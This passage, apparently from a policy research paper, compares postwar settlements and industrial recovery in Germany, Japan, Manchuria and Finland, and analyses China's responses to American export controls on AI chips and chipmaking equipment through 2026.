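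Relations with the Soviet Union were also worsening. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, warned that hungry Germans would turn to communism. The American diplomat George Kennan expected the communists to win China's civil war. Ohno reports that Kennan saw Japan as Asia's only potential military-industrial power, and so wanted it to recover and remain friendly.

The cost of the occupation seems to have led the United States to ease its terms before the Soviet threat did. The American secretary of state promised Germans an economic recovery in September 1946, six months before Truman publicly committed the United States to containing communism. In Japan, the United States was still ordering factories removed in April 1947, after Truman's commitment. *Makin to Department of External Affairs*, a report by the Australian ambassador in Washington, describes an American government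 caught between its wish to make Japan self-supporting and its earlier belief that security required removing Japanese factories. The Soviet threat better explains why the United States went beyond ending the removals and made allies of its former enemies.

In July 1947 Truman replaced the occupation directive JCS 1067 with one that called for a productive Germany. In January 1948 the American government told the Far Eastern Commission that it wanted a self-supporting Japanese economy, according to the U.S. Department of State. That October Truman's National Security Council adopted a new policy on Japan that favoured non-punitive peace terms and the return to public life of purged politicians and businessmen, according to the National Diet Library in Tokyo.

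### Aid, shared control and protection

The Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe, gave West Germany about 1.4 billion of its 13 billion dollars, less than Britain or France received. The plan's conditions may have helped West Germany as much as the money did. The United States asked other recipients not to collect their debts from Germany until Germany had repaid its Marshall aid. West Germany could therefore begin its recovery without the transfer problem Germany had faced in the 1920s.

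In the early 1950s, the European Coal and Steel Community replaced the Ruhr authority, which had controlled German coal and steel. The Community placed the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg under the same rules. France kept its access to German coal, and West Germany got rid of a restriction that had applied to it alone.

The United States also promised to defend both countries. West Germany joined NATO in 1955 and built an army that eventually reached nearly 500,000 men. It placed its combat forces under NATO's command and promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Japan signed a security treaty in 1951 that let American forces stay, and it kept its 1947 constitution, in which it renounced war. These arrangements protected both countries from the Soviet Union and reassured their neighbours that neither would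 act alone.

John Foster Dulles, who negotiated the peace treaty with Japan for the United States, at first wanted the Allies to give up all claims to reparations. He argued that paying them would ruin Japan's economy, and cited Germany's experience after the First World War. After protests from the Philippines and others, the 1951 treaty required Japan to negotiate reparations in the form of labour. Japan's former victims could send raw materials, and Japanese workers would process them for free.

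### The London Debt Agreement

West Germany still owed foreign debts from before the war, including the loans that had financed reparations, and new debts for postwar aid. In the London Debt Agreement of 1953, its creditors cancelled about half of the total. They also capped repayments at a share of export earnings, which the export charge of 1921 had not done, and agreed to renegotiate if the payments proved too heavy. The agreement postponed claims for damage in the Second World War until a final peace settlement.

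Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2019), in *The economic consequences of the 1953 London Debt Agreement*, estimated what would have happened without the debt relief by combining comparison cases, a technique called the synthetic control method. They concluded that total government spending might have been 17 percent lower. Social spending also rose faster than other spending after the agreement. They argue that debt relief helped keep inflation stable and let West Germany build up the dollar reserves it needed to make its currency freely convertible.

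These estimates concern public finances and do not show how much of West Germany's growth came from the agreement. The country was already growing quickly before 1953, after a currency reform in 1948 and the opening of trade within Europe. But creditors could not collect during those years, so some of the benefit of debt relief may have come before the agreement. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues quote Ritschl's stronger view that West Germany owed its economic miracle to the cancellation. A VoxEU column points out that West Germany made its payments with little difficulty, so the creditors may have been more generous than necessary.

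West Germany's parliament at first refused to ratify the agreement despite its generous terms. Supporters of the agreement argued that the country needed to restore its credit, and most West German newspapers preferred a fresh start to continued isolation.

### Why neither country tried to reverse the result

After the First World War the Allies had occupied only part of Germany, and the new republic had no powerful ally when the Depression came. After 1945 many things were different at once:

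| | West Germany | Japan | East Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Whole country; foreign troops stayed | Whole country; foreign troops stayed | Whole country; foreign troops stayed |
| Government | New democracy under Allied supervision | Existing institutions under a new democratic constitution | Communist dictatorship backed by Moscow |
| Protector | United States and its allies | United States | Soviet Union |
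| Economic terms | Harsh at first, much easier by 1950 | Harsh plans, mostly abandoned by 1949 | Heavy removals and reparations until 1953 |
| Living standards | Rose very quickly | Rose very quickly | Rose more slowly |

Total defeat and occupation left Germany and Japan with no opportunity to defy the victors. Germans could hardly claim, as many had after 1918, that their army had never really lost. Occupation explains the first ten years well, but West Germany and Japan later recovered much of their independence and became rich enough to rearm heavily. The American forces still stationed there and the danger of nuclear war would have made a war of revenge extremely risky, but they do not explain why few politicians in either country wanted one.

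**New governments** probably changed the two states' aims, which fits the finding that peace lasts longer when victors replace the loser's leaders. But attitudes changed more slowly. In repeated American surveys in the late 1940s, about half of the Germans questioned thought Nazism had been a good idea badly carried out. Japan kept its emperor and most of its civil service. Nobusuke Kishi, a wartime minister whom the Americans had imprisoned as a suspected war criminal, became prime minister in 1957. He disliked the unequal security treaty with the United States and negotiated a better one. A new system can therefore restrain people who held power under the old one, provided that cooperation also lets them improve their country's position.

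**A common enemy**, the Soviet Union, gave the Western victors a reason to be generous and made West Germans and Japanese less likely to fear American power. This cannot be the whole explanation, because neither country tried to overturn the postwar settlement when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, though by then both had been American allies for decades.

**Prosperity** reduced the appeal of nationalist parties. In 1951, when many West Germans were still poor and unemployment was high, a neo-Nazi party won 11 percent of the vote in the state of Lower Saxony. The constitutional court banned it the following year, so it is hard to know how far it would have declined by itself. Another far-right party entered several state parliaments after a mild recession in 1966–67, but it failed to enter the national parliament in 1969, when the economy had recovered. The Nazi vote had depended on unemployment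 in a similar way, though on a much larger scale.

Lenient terms explain less than people often assume, because the settlement was harsher overall than the Treaty of Versailles. Germany lost about a quarter of its 1937 territory, the victors divided the rest, and around 12 million Germans fled or were driven from their homes in eastern Europe. West Germany refused for years to recognise Germany's new eastern border, and a party for the expelled Germans won 5.9 percent of the national vote in 1953. But the government never tried to take the land back by force. It accepted the border in practice in 1970 and confirmed it in 1990.

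Leniency probably mattered most when combined with the other conditions. The Allies had also made concessions to Germany around 1930, but they were withdrawing their troops at the same time. After 1945 they eased the economic terms while keeping their forces in place. West Germany and Japan could also recover some losses peacefully. France let the Saar rejoin West Germany in 1957, and the United States returned Okinawa to Japan in 1972. Both countries gained more by cooperating than they could have hoped to win by defiance.

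### The comparison with East Germany

The Soviet Union took far more factories and goods from East Germany than the western Allies took from their zones. East Germany did not try to overturn the postwar settlement either, which is evidence that harsh terms do not inevitably lead to a war of revenge. Soviet troops were stationed throughout the country, and its government could not have fought a war without Moscow's approval.

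East Germans still resisted. In June 1953 an increase in work quotas set off strikes and protests in hundreds of towns. The protesters demanded lower quotas and free elections, and Soviet forces used tanks to put down the uprising. Around three million people left for the West before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. When the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, declined to use force in 1989, the communist government collapsed within months, and in 1990 East Germans voted for parties that promised rapid unification.

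In East Germany, occupation alone could prevent defiance for more than forty years, but the settlement depended on troops to the end. West Germany's settlement survived the end of the Cold War and the departure of most foreign forces. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of East Germany's harsher economic terms, because East Germany was also a dictatorship and its people could compare themselves with a richer democracy next door.

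### Conditions an undefeated nuclear power could accept

Occupation removed West Germany's and Japan's opportunity to defy the terms after 1945, but nobody could occupy a nuclear power such as China without suffering unacceptable harm. Outsiders could not install a new government there either, and demanding one would give the existing leaders a stronger reason to keep every source of power they had.

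A state making demands may share an enemy with its rival, but it cannot create one at will. Washington relaxed its controls on technology exports to China while the two countries cooperated against the Soviet Union in the 1970s and 1980s. The arrangement weakened once the Soviet threat had gone.

Prosperity and lenient terms would be easier to offer. An agreement could give the rival access to markets or set up joint control, as the European Coal and Steel Community did when France accepted the same rules as West Germany. But West Germany grew rich after the Allies had dropped most limits on its industry. A lasting limit on an important technology would reduce the rival's growth, so the state imposing it would have to offer more in return.

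Security guarantees would be the hardest to reproduce. The United States could protect West Germany and Japan because they feared a different country, the Soviet Union. China would want protection from the United States itself, and no third power is strong enough to provide it.

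## How quickly does a stripped economy regain its capacity?

Economies that lost machines but kept their skilled workers have often rebuilt within five to ten years, when they could buy equipment and nobody stopped them. West German industry had almost come to a halt in early 1946, but by 1950 it was producing more than before the war. Losing experienced people, suppliers or markets usually does more lasting damage than losing ordinary machines. Advanced chip production would probably take longer to restore, because it needs specialised equipment that only a few foreign companies make.

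### Losing people and losing machines

From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, and Allied bombs destroyed university buildings during the Second World War. Some science departments lost many people and others none, and the bombing was just as uneven. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used these differences to compare the loss of scientists with the loss of buildings.

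A department that lost 10 percent of its scientists produced 0.2 standard deviations less research in the short run, and its output stayed lower in the long run. A department that lost 10 percent of its facilities produced only 0.05 standard deviations less, and it recovered. If the damage grows in proportion to the loss, destroying all of a department's facilities would at first reduce its research by as much as dismissing a quarter of its scientists. Dismissing star scientists did much more harm than dismissing others, because the stars had attracted other successful researchers.

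These figures probably understate how much equipment matters in industry, because some of the departments were in mathematics, and a mathematician can work almost anywhere. Baruffaldi and Gaessler's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation & Competition, 2021) examines fires, floods and explosions at research institutions. The study found that scientists who lost only generic equipment recovered quickly, while those who lost specialised equipment and materials, built up over time for a particular line of research, produced substantially less for a long time afterwards. Scientists in older laboratories were more likely to change direction and recover, presumably because more of what they had lost was obsolete.

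The optical company Carl Zeiss lost both people and machines. In June 1945, shortly before Jena joined the Soviet zone, American troops left the city and took about 80 of the company's managers and scientists west. The Soviet authorities then removed most of the machines from the Jena works and sent about 300 specialists to the Soviet Union for several years. Both halves of the company recovered. The Jena works became one of East Germany's best-known exporters. The group in the west started a new company with very little equipment, but its founders had experience and could find suppliers and foreign customers in West Germany. That company's successor now makes the mirrors for ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

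### Why West German industry recovered quickly

West German industry lost less in the war and the occupation than most people thought at the time. *The Audit of Defeat*, a chapter on the condition of the German economy in 1945, reports that bombing and ground fighting destroyed about 17 percent of its capital stock (buildings and equipment) and seriously damaged only 6.5 percent of its machinery. Reparations and the return of looted property took roughly another 4 percent of the capital stock.

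These losses were smaller than industry's gains while Germany was arming. Its capital stock grew by about 75 percent between 1936 and 1943, and the number of machine tools in Germany rose from 1.3 million in 1938 to 2.1 million in 1943. Many were modern machines for mass production. West German industry therefore still had more capital in 1948 than before the war.

West Germany's population also grew, from under 40 million in 1939 to almost 48 million in 1950, as refugees and expelled Germans arrived from the east, and its labour force grew by more than 12 percent. Large wartime profits allowed firms to keep their skilled workers even when there was little work for them.

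The threat of dismantling did almost as much harm as dismantling itself. As in Japan, owners neglected factories they expected to lose. *The Audit of Defeat* cites an estimate that this fear reduced the industrial capital stock by nearly 3 percent between April 1945 and June 1948, and left the remaining machines older and in worse condition.

Some industries and companies suffered much more than the average. The aircraft industry lost almost all its machinery, and shipbuilders and makers of electrical equipment lost a substantial part of theirs. Opel, which had dominated the German car market before the war, lost its factories in Brandenburg to the Soviet authorities, and the Americans dismantled part of its main plant at Rüsselsheim. Volkswagen was also on the list for dismantling, but in 1947 the British and American authorities raised the limit on car production from 40,000 to 160,000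 a year and spared its plant. Volkswagen and Ford kept nearly all their equipment, most of it recently installed, and took a much larger share of the market than before the war.

Dismantling can permanently change which companies lead an industry, even if the industry recovers. Opel's rivals could replace its production because they used similar machines and the same suppliers. A country with only one company able to make an important product could not replace lost production this way.

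### What held East Germany back

East German industry lost far more of its capital, mainly because the Soviet Union took most of its reparations from its own zone.

| | West Germany | East Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial capital during the war (1936 = 100) | About 175 in 1943 | Over 140 in 1944 |
| Industrial capital in 1948 (1936 = 100) | Over 100 | About 80 |
| Share taken as reparations | About 4 percent | Perhaps 30 percent of what survived the war |

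The 30 percent estimate comes from Baar, Karlsch and Matschke, who presented it to the German parliament after reunification. Earlier estimates were often lower, but this one fits the other figures in the table. If the war destroyed the same proportion of capital in the east as in the west, it would have reduced the East German index from 140 to about 116. Removing 30 percent of that would have left 81.

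A loss of this size seems large enough to explain why East Germany became poorer than West Germany. Ritschl and Vonyó (2014) tested this in *The roots of economic failure* using growth accounting, which divides a change in output into the parts due to changes in capital, the number of workers, and total factor productivity. Total factor productivity measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of capital and labour.

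Economists often assume that a 1 percent change in capital changes output by about a third of a percent. Under that assumption, a fall in East German capital from 140 to 80, with the same workers and productivity, would leave this fraction of the original output:

(80 ÷ 140)^(1/3) = 0.83

If the economy lost 43 percent of its capital, its output would fall by about 17 percent. But German industrial production at the start of 1946 was about a fifth of its prewar level, so most of the collapse must have had other causes.

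Ritschl and Vonyó found that productivity drove both the collapse and the recovery in the two parts of Germany, and that changes in capital and labour mattered much less. West German industry was already producing more per worker before the economic reforms of 1948 could have had much effect. They conclude that the early gap between east and west was mainly due to the division of the country, and that dismantling alone cannot explain East Germany's lag. Before the war, factories in the east had bought much of their coal and steel from the west. After the division, many had machines and workers but could not get the right materials.

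Losing one part of an economy can disrupt the rest, as had already happened in wartime Germany. Between August 1944 and February 1945, monthly coal production in the Ruhr fell by about half, yet stocks of coal and coke there increased fivefold because bombing had wrecked the railways and canals needed to deliver them. Factories elsewhere ran short of fuel although most of their machines still worked.

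The growth accounting above may understate the effect of removing machines selectively, because it treats capital as a single quantity and so assumes that firms can use the remaining machines in place of the missing ones. If the occupier takes the only press that can make a certain part, production of everything that needs the part may stop. Dismantling could therefore have indirectly caused some of the fall in productivity that Ritschl and Vonyó measured.

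Other evidence supports their conclusion, however. Ritschl, in *An Exercise in Futility*, calculates that migration outweighed the Soviet removals, so East and West Germany had similar capital per worker around 1950. The gap in output per worker also grew much larger after the removals ended. Sleifer (2003), in *Falling Behind*, reports that output per worker in East German industry fell from 91 percent of the West German level in 1936 to 31 percent in 1991. A one-time loss of machines should matter less as firms replace them, so central planning and the emigration of skilled people better explain most of the later gap.

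### Manchuria's steelworks

The Soviet removals from Manchuria in 1945 and 1946 were probably more damaging in proportion to the region's industry. Edwin Pauley, who had planned the reparations from Japan, inspected Manchuria in 1946 and estimated the direct damage at $858 million and the cost of replacing everything at about $2 billion. He also estimated that the region had lost about 70 percent of its electricity generating capacity. These figures are rough, because looters and the Chinese civil war had also damaged the plants, and the American government had a reason to emphasise Soviet responsibility.

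Judging by China's steel output, the stripped industry took six or seven years to recover fully, with most of the rebuilding in the last three or four, after the fighting in Manchuria had ended. The country made about 920,000 tons in 1943, nearly all of it in Manchuria, but only about 160,000 tons in 1949. By 1952 output had reached 1.35 million tons.

Japanese engineers who had stayed behind helped China repair the steelworks at Anshan, and from 1950 the Soviet Union supplied new equipment and specialists to the region it had stripped. Machines are of limited use without people who can run them. In research on technical assistance and the Soviet Union, Markevich and Santavirta found that local skills and the absence of language barriers were important for absorbing new technology. The need for skilled workers also limits what the victor gains from dismantling, since a factory's machines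 may be worth much less without their operators.

### Demands that left industry able to grow

Finland's reparations took an average of 4 percent of its yearly output from 1944 to 1952 and forced it to expand its heavy industry, according to *War Reparations, Structural Change, and Intergenerational Mobility* (Mitrunen, 2025). The country was still largely agricultural, so its government gave extensive temporary support to the industries that made the reparation goods.

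Mitrunen used newly digitised records to measure what happened after this support ended. He used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in industries that had to supply the Soviet Union with the change in other industries over the same years. If both groups had grown by 30 percent because the whole economy was expanding, the estimated effect would be zero. He found lasting increases in production and employment in the supported industries. The places where these industries were concentrated also became more industrial.

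Soviet demand may also explain why Finnish industry grew. The Soviet Union continued to buy Finnish ships and machinery after the reparations ended, so the new factories did not immediately have to compete for customers in the West. Without that market, some of them might have closed. Finland also raised foreign loans to buy equipment and materials. Its experience is good evidence that heavy reparations need not reduce a country's industrial capacity, but it had suppliers, a guaranteed customer and a government free to invest. A state under a production ban would lack at least that freedom to invest.

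German industry also kept its capacity when the United States seized its patents in the First World War and licensed them to American firms. Economists call this compulsory licensing, because the owners did not consent. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, analysed nearly 130,000 chemical inventions and found that the licensing increased invention in the United States by 20 percent.

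Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2017), in *Compulsory Licensing and Innovation*, found that the United States' compulsory licensing of German patents was associated with a 28 percent increase in German invention, even though German inventors had learned that a foreign government could take their patents. They compared patenting in Germany before and after 1918, in fields where the United States had licensed German patents and in fields where it had not. The data covered nearly 80,000 German patents and almost 700 licences granted between 1919 and 1926, according to Queen's School of Business' *When Breaking Patent Rights Is Good for Innovation*.

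Competition probably explains the increase in patenting. German firms that had lost their protected position in the American market had to invent more to stay ahead, and new inventors entered the same fields. The Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, which summarizes an earlier version of the research, reports that the increase was largest in fields that had little competition before. Among individual firms, patenting rose by 91 percent, from an average of 0.46 patents per firm in each field each year to about 0.88.

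The fields with licences could have differed from the others in ways that affected the result. But Baten and colleagues think wartime demand led the United States to license patents in fields with poorer prospects in Germany, in which case the true effect would be larger than the estimate. The finding is still weak evidence about the effects of dismantling, because German chemical firms kept the means to respond to the new competition.

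### Rebuilding chip production

A state that lost its data centres could replace them quickly if it could still buy chips. In 2024 the American company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a disused factory in Memphis in about four months. AI chips are generic equipment that any buyer can use, and researchers don't have to build them for a particular project. The main delay would come from finding enough chips, electricity and cooling equipment.

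Chip factories take years to build and bring into production, even when every supplier cooperates. TSMC began building its first advanced factory in Arizona in April 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024. Its factory at Kumamoto in Japan, which makes less advanced chips, took about two years and eight months from the start of construction to mass production. Both projects had government subsidies and a parent company that already knew how to make the chips.

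Finding and training staff also slowed the Arizona project. In 2023 TSMC said it did not have enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and it brought technicians from Taiwan. It also sent hundreds of new American engineers to Taiwan for training, often for a year or more. A country whose chip factories had just been dismantled would already have trained engineers, which could save much of this time. But some might emigrate or change careers before the factories were rebuilt, and their knowledge would become less useful as the technology changed.

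Experienced staff can restore a damaged factory within months when suppliers cooperate. On 19 March 2021, a fire ruined 23 machines at a Japanese plant owned by Renesas, which makes chips for cars. The plant resumed production after four weeks and returned to its earlier level in about three months. But Renesas lost only a small part of its equipment, and toolmakers hurried to send replacements. If they had refused, even a few missing machines could have kept the plant closed.

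A state under an agreement to give up chip production would face such refusals if foreign governments enforced the ban. West German firms could replace most of what they lost with machines from other German makers, but no other company could supply a substitute for ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Each of these machines needs parts from many specialised suppliers. A factory without them could use older lithography machines and expose the same layer several times, but this costs more and tends to produce more defective chips.

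Developing a replacement for the missing machine could take far longer than rebuilding the factory. ASML and its partners began working on extreme ultraviolet lithography in the 1990s, and the first chips made with it reached customers in 2019. A latecomer should be able to move faster, because it knows that the method works and can study existing machines or hire people who have worked on them. China could also build on its experience making some of its own AI chips. The work would therefore take longer than the three or four years needed to build a factory with foreign help, but probably less than the two decades ASML needed.

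Any delay also sets producers back further in this industry than it did in steel. A ton of ordinary steel made in a rebuilt works in 1950 was about as useful as a ton made in 1940. If sales of AI computing power kept doubling every nine months, factories that returned to their old output after three years would have only a sixteenth of their former market share.

Japan's aircraft makers fell behind when they missed the start of the jet age. Rebuilding can offset some of the loss, because a country that has to replace everything can install the newest equipment. West German car makers benefited from having modern machines after the war. A stripped chip industry would get that benefit only if the companies with the newest tools were willing and allowed to sell them.

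## How has China responded to limits on its access to AI chips?

China has responded to American chip controls mainly by building up its own suppliers and restricting exports of minerals that American industry needs. Since 2025 it has also refused many of the chips that the United States allows it to buy. The controls have kept China far behind in computing power, but its best AI models trail the best American ones by much less.

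The chip controls are the closest current case of one power limiting another's industrial capacity. They restrict China's access to new chips and machines but do not require it to give up those it already has. China never agreed to the controls, so a Chinese company that buys smuggled chips is evading American law but not breaking a commitment by its government.

### Four years of rules and reversals

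| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Protests and supports domestic suppliers |
| October 2023 | Tightens the limits to catch chips that Nvidia had designed for China | Buys a newer, slower Nvidia chip, the H20 |
| December 2024 | Restricts more equipment and many more Chinese companies | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
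| April 2025 | Blocks the H20 and raises tariffs | Requires export licences for seven rare earths |
| July–September 2025 | Allows the H20 again | Discourages companies from buying it |
| October–November 2025 | Agrees a trade truce | Widens its rare-earth controls, then suspends the new ones |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Allows sales of the more powerful H200 | Restricts H200 imports |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries | Threatens countermeasures but extends its suspensions |

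Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with the 2023 US export rules, but the United States blocked its sale to China. Three months later the Trump administration reversed the decision, and in August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia over alleged security weaknesses in the chip, and Chinese officials reportedly urged companies to avoid it.

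The H200 was a larger concession. Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, puts it about 30 percent ahead of Huawei's best chip at the time. The American rules of January 2026 capped exports to China at half the quantity sold to American customers and required an independent laboratory to test the chips first, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

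Most of these chips, about 600,000 H200s, were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. An H200 has the same raw computing power as an H100, so China was keeping out nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025.

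On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200 chips to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, then told CNBC that it no longer ships the H200 to anyone, according to *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200*, by the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026). The decision may therefore have more to do with the chip's age than with either government.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. The 2023 rules banned shipments to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not expressly cover renting, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Data centres in Malaysia and neighbouring countries filled with American chips, partly to serve Chinese customers.

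The Commerce Department closed this route on 16 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere if they know it will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the limit is low:

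one H100 = 989 × 16 = about 15,800 units

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s

That is less than 1 percent of the number of chips xAI first installed in Memphis. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owners start renting them to Chinese companies on this scale, and data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain licences. Chinese companies could therefore lose computing power they use today, and no earlier control had threatened so much of it. But the chips belong to other companies and are outside China.

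Some sellers have gone further than the rule requires. They told cloud companies that they must drop all Chinese customers to keep buying Nvidia chips, according to Singh in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*.

### Restrictions on minerals

China has retaliated by restricting exports of materials that are hard to buy elsewhere. Many observers saw its December 2024 export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony as a response to new American chip rules, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The April 2025 licensing requirement for rare-earth exports followed President Trump's tariffs, so it is weaker evidence that China was responding to chip controls.

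In October 2025 China extended its rare-earth controls to products that other countries make with Chinese materials. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a short online briefing, points out that the United States has long used the same method for chips. China acted ten days after the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms it had already blacklisted. That November both governments suspended their new measures for a year.

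The exchange supports Bresnick's argument that rare earths gave China leverage over American technology policy. But this leverage did not stop the United States from restricting overseas computing a year later. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. A week later, the ministry extended its suspension of the 2024 mineral ban until late January 2027. It had already extended the pause on the October 2025 rare-earth controls until 10 January, when the trade truce also expires.

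### The gap in computing power

Huawei is expected to be China's main source of AI chips, but it is falling further behind Nvidia. It would produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027, according to an analysis cited in *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. Phillips-Robins, then a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, cites estimates that American companies would produce at least 20 times as much computing power as Chinese companies in 2025 and at least 50 times as much in 2026.

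Chinese chip production can grow even as its share falls. If Nvidia's output grew at the industry's recent pace, doubling every nine months, it would reach about 2.5 times its starting level in a year. Huawei's share could then halve while its output grew by a quarter. Chinese companies are getting better at making chips, but their foreign competitors are improving and expanding faster.

China's AI chips lag behind Nvidia's in large part because of limits on equipment. China cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and according to Anthropic, it cannot yet make the specialised memory for AI chips on a large scale. Huawei did not expect to match Nvidia's H200 until late 2027, more than three years after that chip's release.

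Prices suggest that computing power has become scarce in China. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about 900,000 dollars) on the country's unofficial market, three times as much as a year earlier, according to one of CNA's sources. Beijing's own import limits helped cause the shortage, so the increase is not due to American controls alone.

Chinese models lag American ones by much less than the gap in compute might suggest. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that the best American systems were at least several months ahead. By Epoch AI's count, the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If American compute doubles every nine months, China has roughly what the United States had two years ago, so a lag of only several months in models needs further explanation.

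Anthropic attributes Chinese AI developers' progress to talented researchers, smuggled and rented chips, and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Copying existing advances also usually takes fewer resources than making new ones, and American companies use much of their compute to serve customers rather than develop models. Some Chinese developers do not use American chips. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) describes GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, as similar to American products in coding ability and entirely reliant on Chinese chips.

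### Did controls spur Chinese research?

Export controls raise demand for domestic substitutes, which gives companies a reason to do more research. They also cut companies off from foreign tools and colleagues, which makes research harder. Studies of Chinese companies have found evidence of both effects.

Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, found large increases in Chinese companies' research and patenting after a 2007 American rule restricted goods with possible military uses. The government first targeted 77 product categories and then dropped 18, so the researchers could compare companies that imported the controlled goods with companies that imported the dropped ones. Those importing controlled goods raised their research spending by 49 percent, their patenting by 41 percent and their number of active inventors by 30 percent relative to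 the others. The two groups may have differed in other ways, because officials chose which goods to drop partly by their military relevance.

The US Entity List names foreign companies to which exporters may not sell controlled American goods without a licence. It included 3 Chinese companies in 1997 and 345 in 2022. Cao, De Nicola and colleagues found in *Technological Decoupling?* that listed companies produced fewer and worse patents, mainly because they worked less with American inventors. The companies that suffered least already had many patents or worked in fields where China was close to the American level.

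*Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) compared companies on the U.S. Entity List with similar companies not on it, using data from 2015 to 2022, and found no increase in research spending. But *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* found that research spending and patent applications rose between 2017 and 2022 among companies traded on mainland China's stock exchanges, mainly those facing strong competition.

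Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of companies, since listed companies can usually raise money more easily. Patent counts are also unreliable in China, where local governments have often paid companies to apply for patents. Cao and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using citations to judge the patents' quality.

The evidence that Chinese suppliers replaced American ones is more consistent. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* found that when the United States added a Chinese company to the Entity List, shares in the company's Chinese suppliers gained 3.48 percent and shares in its American suppliers lost 2.93 percent, after adjusting for general market movements. Investors apparently expected the orders to move to China. Chinese suppliers also produced more innovations afterwards, led by state-owned companies, which suggests that government policy, as well as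 the market, was guiding the replacement.

China also received less American technology through patents, which publish the details of an invention. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American applications for Chinese patents fell by 12 to 40 percent in restricted fields, relative to other fields.

These company studies are only indirect evidence about AI chips. Two have data only up to 2022, the year the chip controls began, and the 2007 rule covered goods that companies could sometimes buy from other countries. The studies show that denying companies access can increase their effort, but not how soon that effort would produce advanced chips.

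### Anger or insurance?

Chinese leaders wanted the country to make its own chips well before 2022. They set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and their 2015 *Made in China 2025* plan called for Chinese companies to supply 70 percent of the country's core components and materials by 2025. In 2016 President Xi Jinping described reliance on others for core technology as China's greatest hidden danger. Two years later the United States temporarily cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from American parts, which nearly put it out of business.

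The controls helped China's existing policy of self-reliance by giving Chinese chipmakers more customers. Chinese AI companies had preferred Nvidia's chips and software, so Huawei had struggled to win the sales it needed to improve its own. Once American supplies became unreliable, even companies with no interest in national self-reliance had a commercial reason to buy Chinese chips. Iraq, by contrast, started its secret weapons programme in response to the raid on Osirak.

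Nvidia's H20 chip showed how unreliable American supplies were. Even if Nvidia and its customers followed the rules, the United States could change them at any time. The 2026 rule on renting computing power overseas added to this uncertainty. The Commerce Department claims that the 2023 rules had always banned such rentals, although many companies had understood them differently. Washington had a commitment problem here too, because it could not credibly promise to keep allowing sales.

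Beijing gave priority to Huawei's future sales over stockpiling H200s. Fear of being cut off could also have led it to stockpile, since chips already in the country would keep working after a new ban. Phillips-Robins reports that the Ministry of State Security considered making buyers explain why they could not use Huawei products. In late 2025 Beijing reportedly also told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips.

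Some evidence suggests that China acted partly out of anger. In July 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Press reports said that senior Chinese officials found this insulting and that it contributed to the campaign against the H20. But the remark would also have alarmed officials who were not offended, because Lutnick openly described dependence as the aim of the sales.

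China seems to have refused American chips more to protect itself against losing access to them than out of anger. According to a July 2026 report cited by CNA, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, but should prefer Chinese chips for running them. Nvidia's advantage matters most in training. A government acting mainly out of anger would have had less reason to make this distinction, and little reason to extend the suspension of its mineral ban a week after the new American rule.

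China's public statements mix grievance with bargaining. After that rule, the foreign ministry accused the United States of "economic coercion" and of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The remarks that Xinhua reported did not mention the century of humiliation. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and asked for talks in the same statement. When a journalist asked on 23 November whether China was negotiating to buy less advanced American chips, the foreign ministry spokesman referred to its earlier position, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*.

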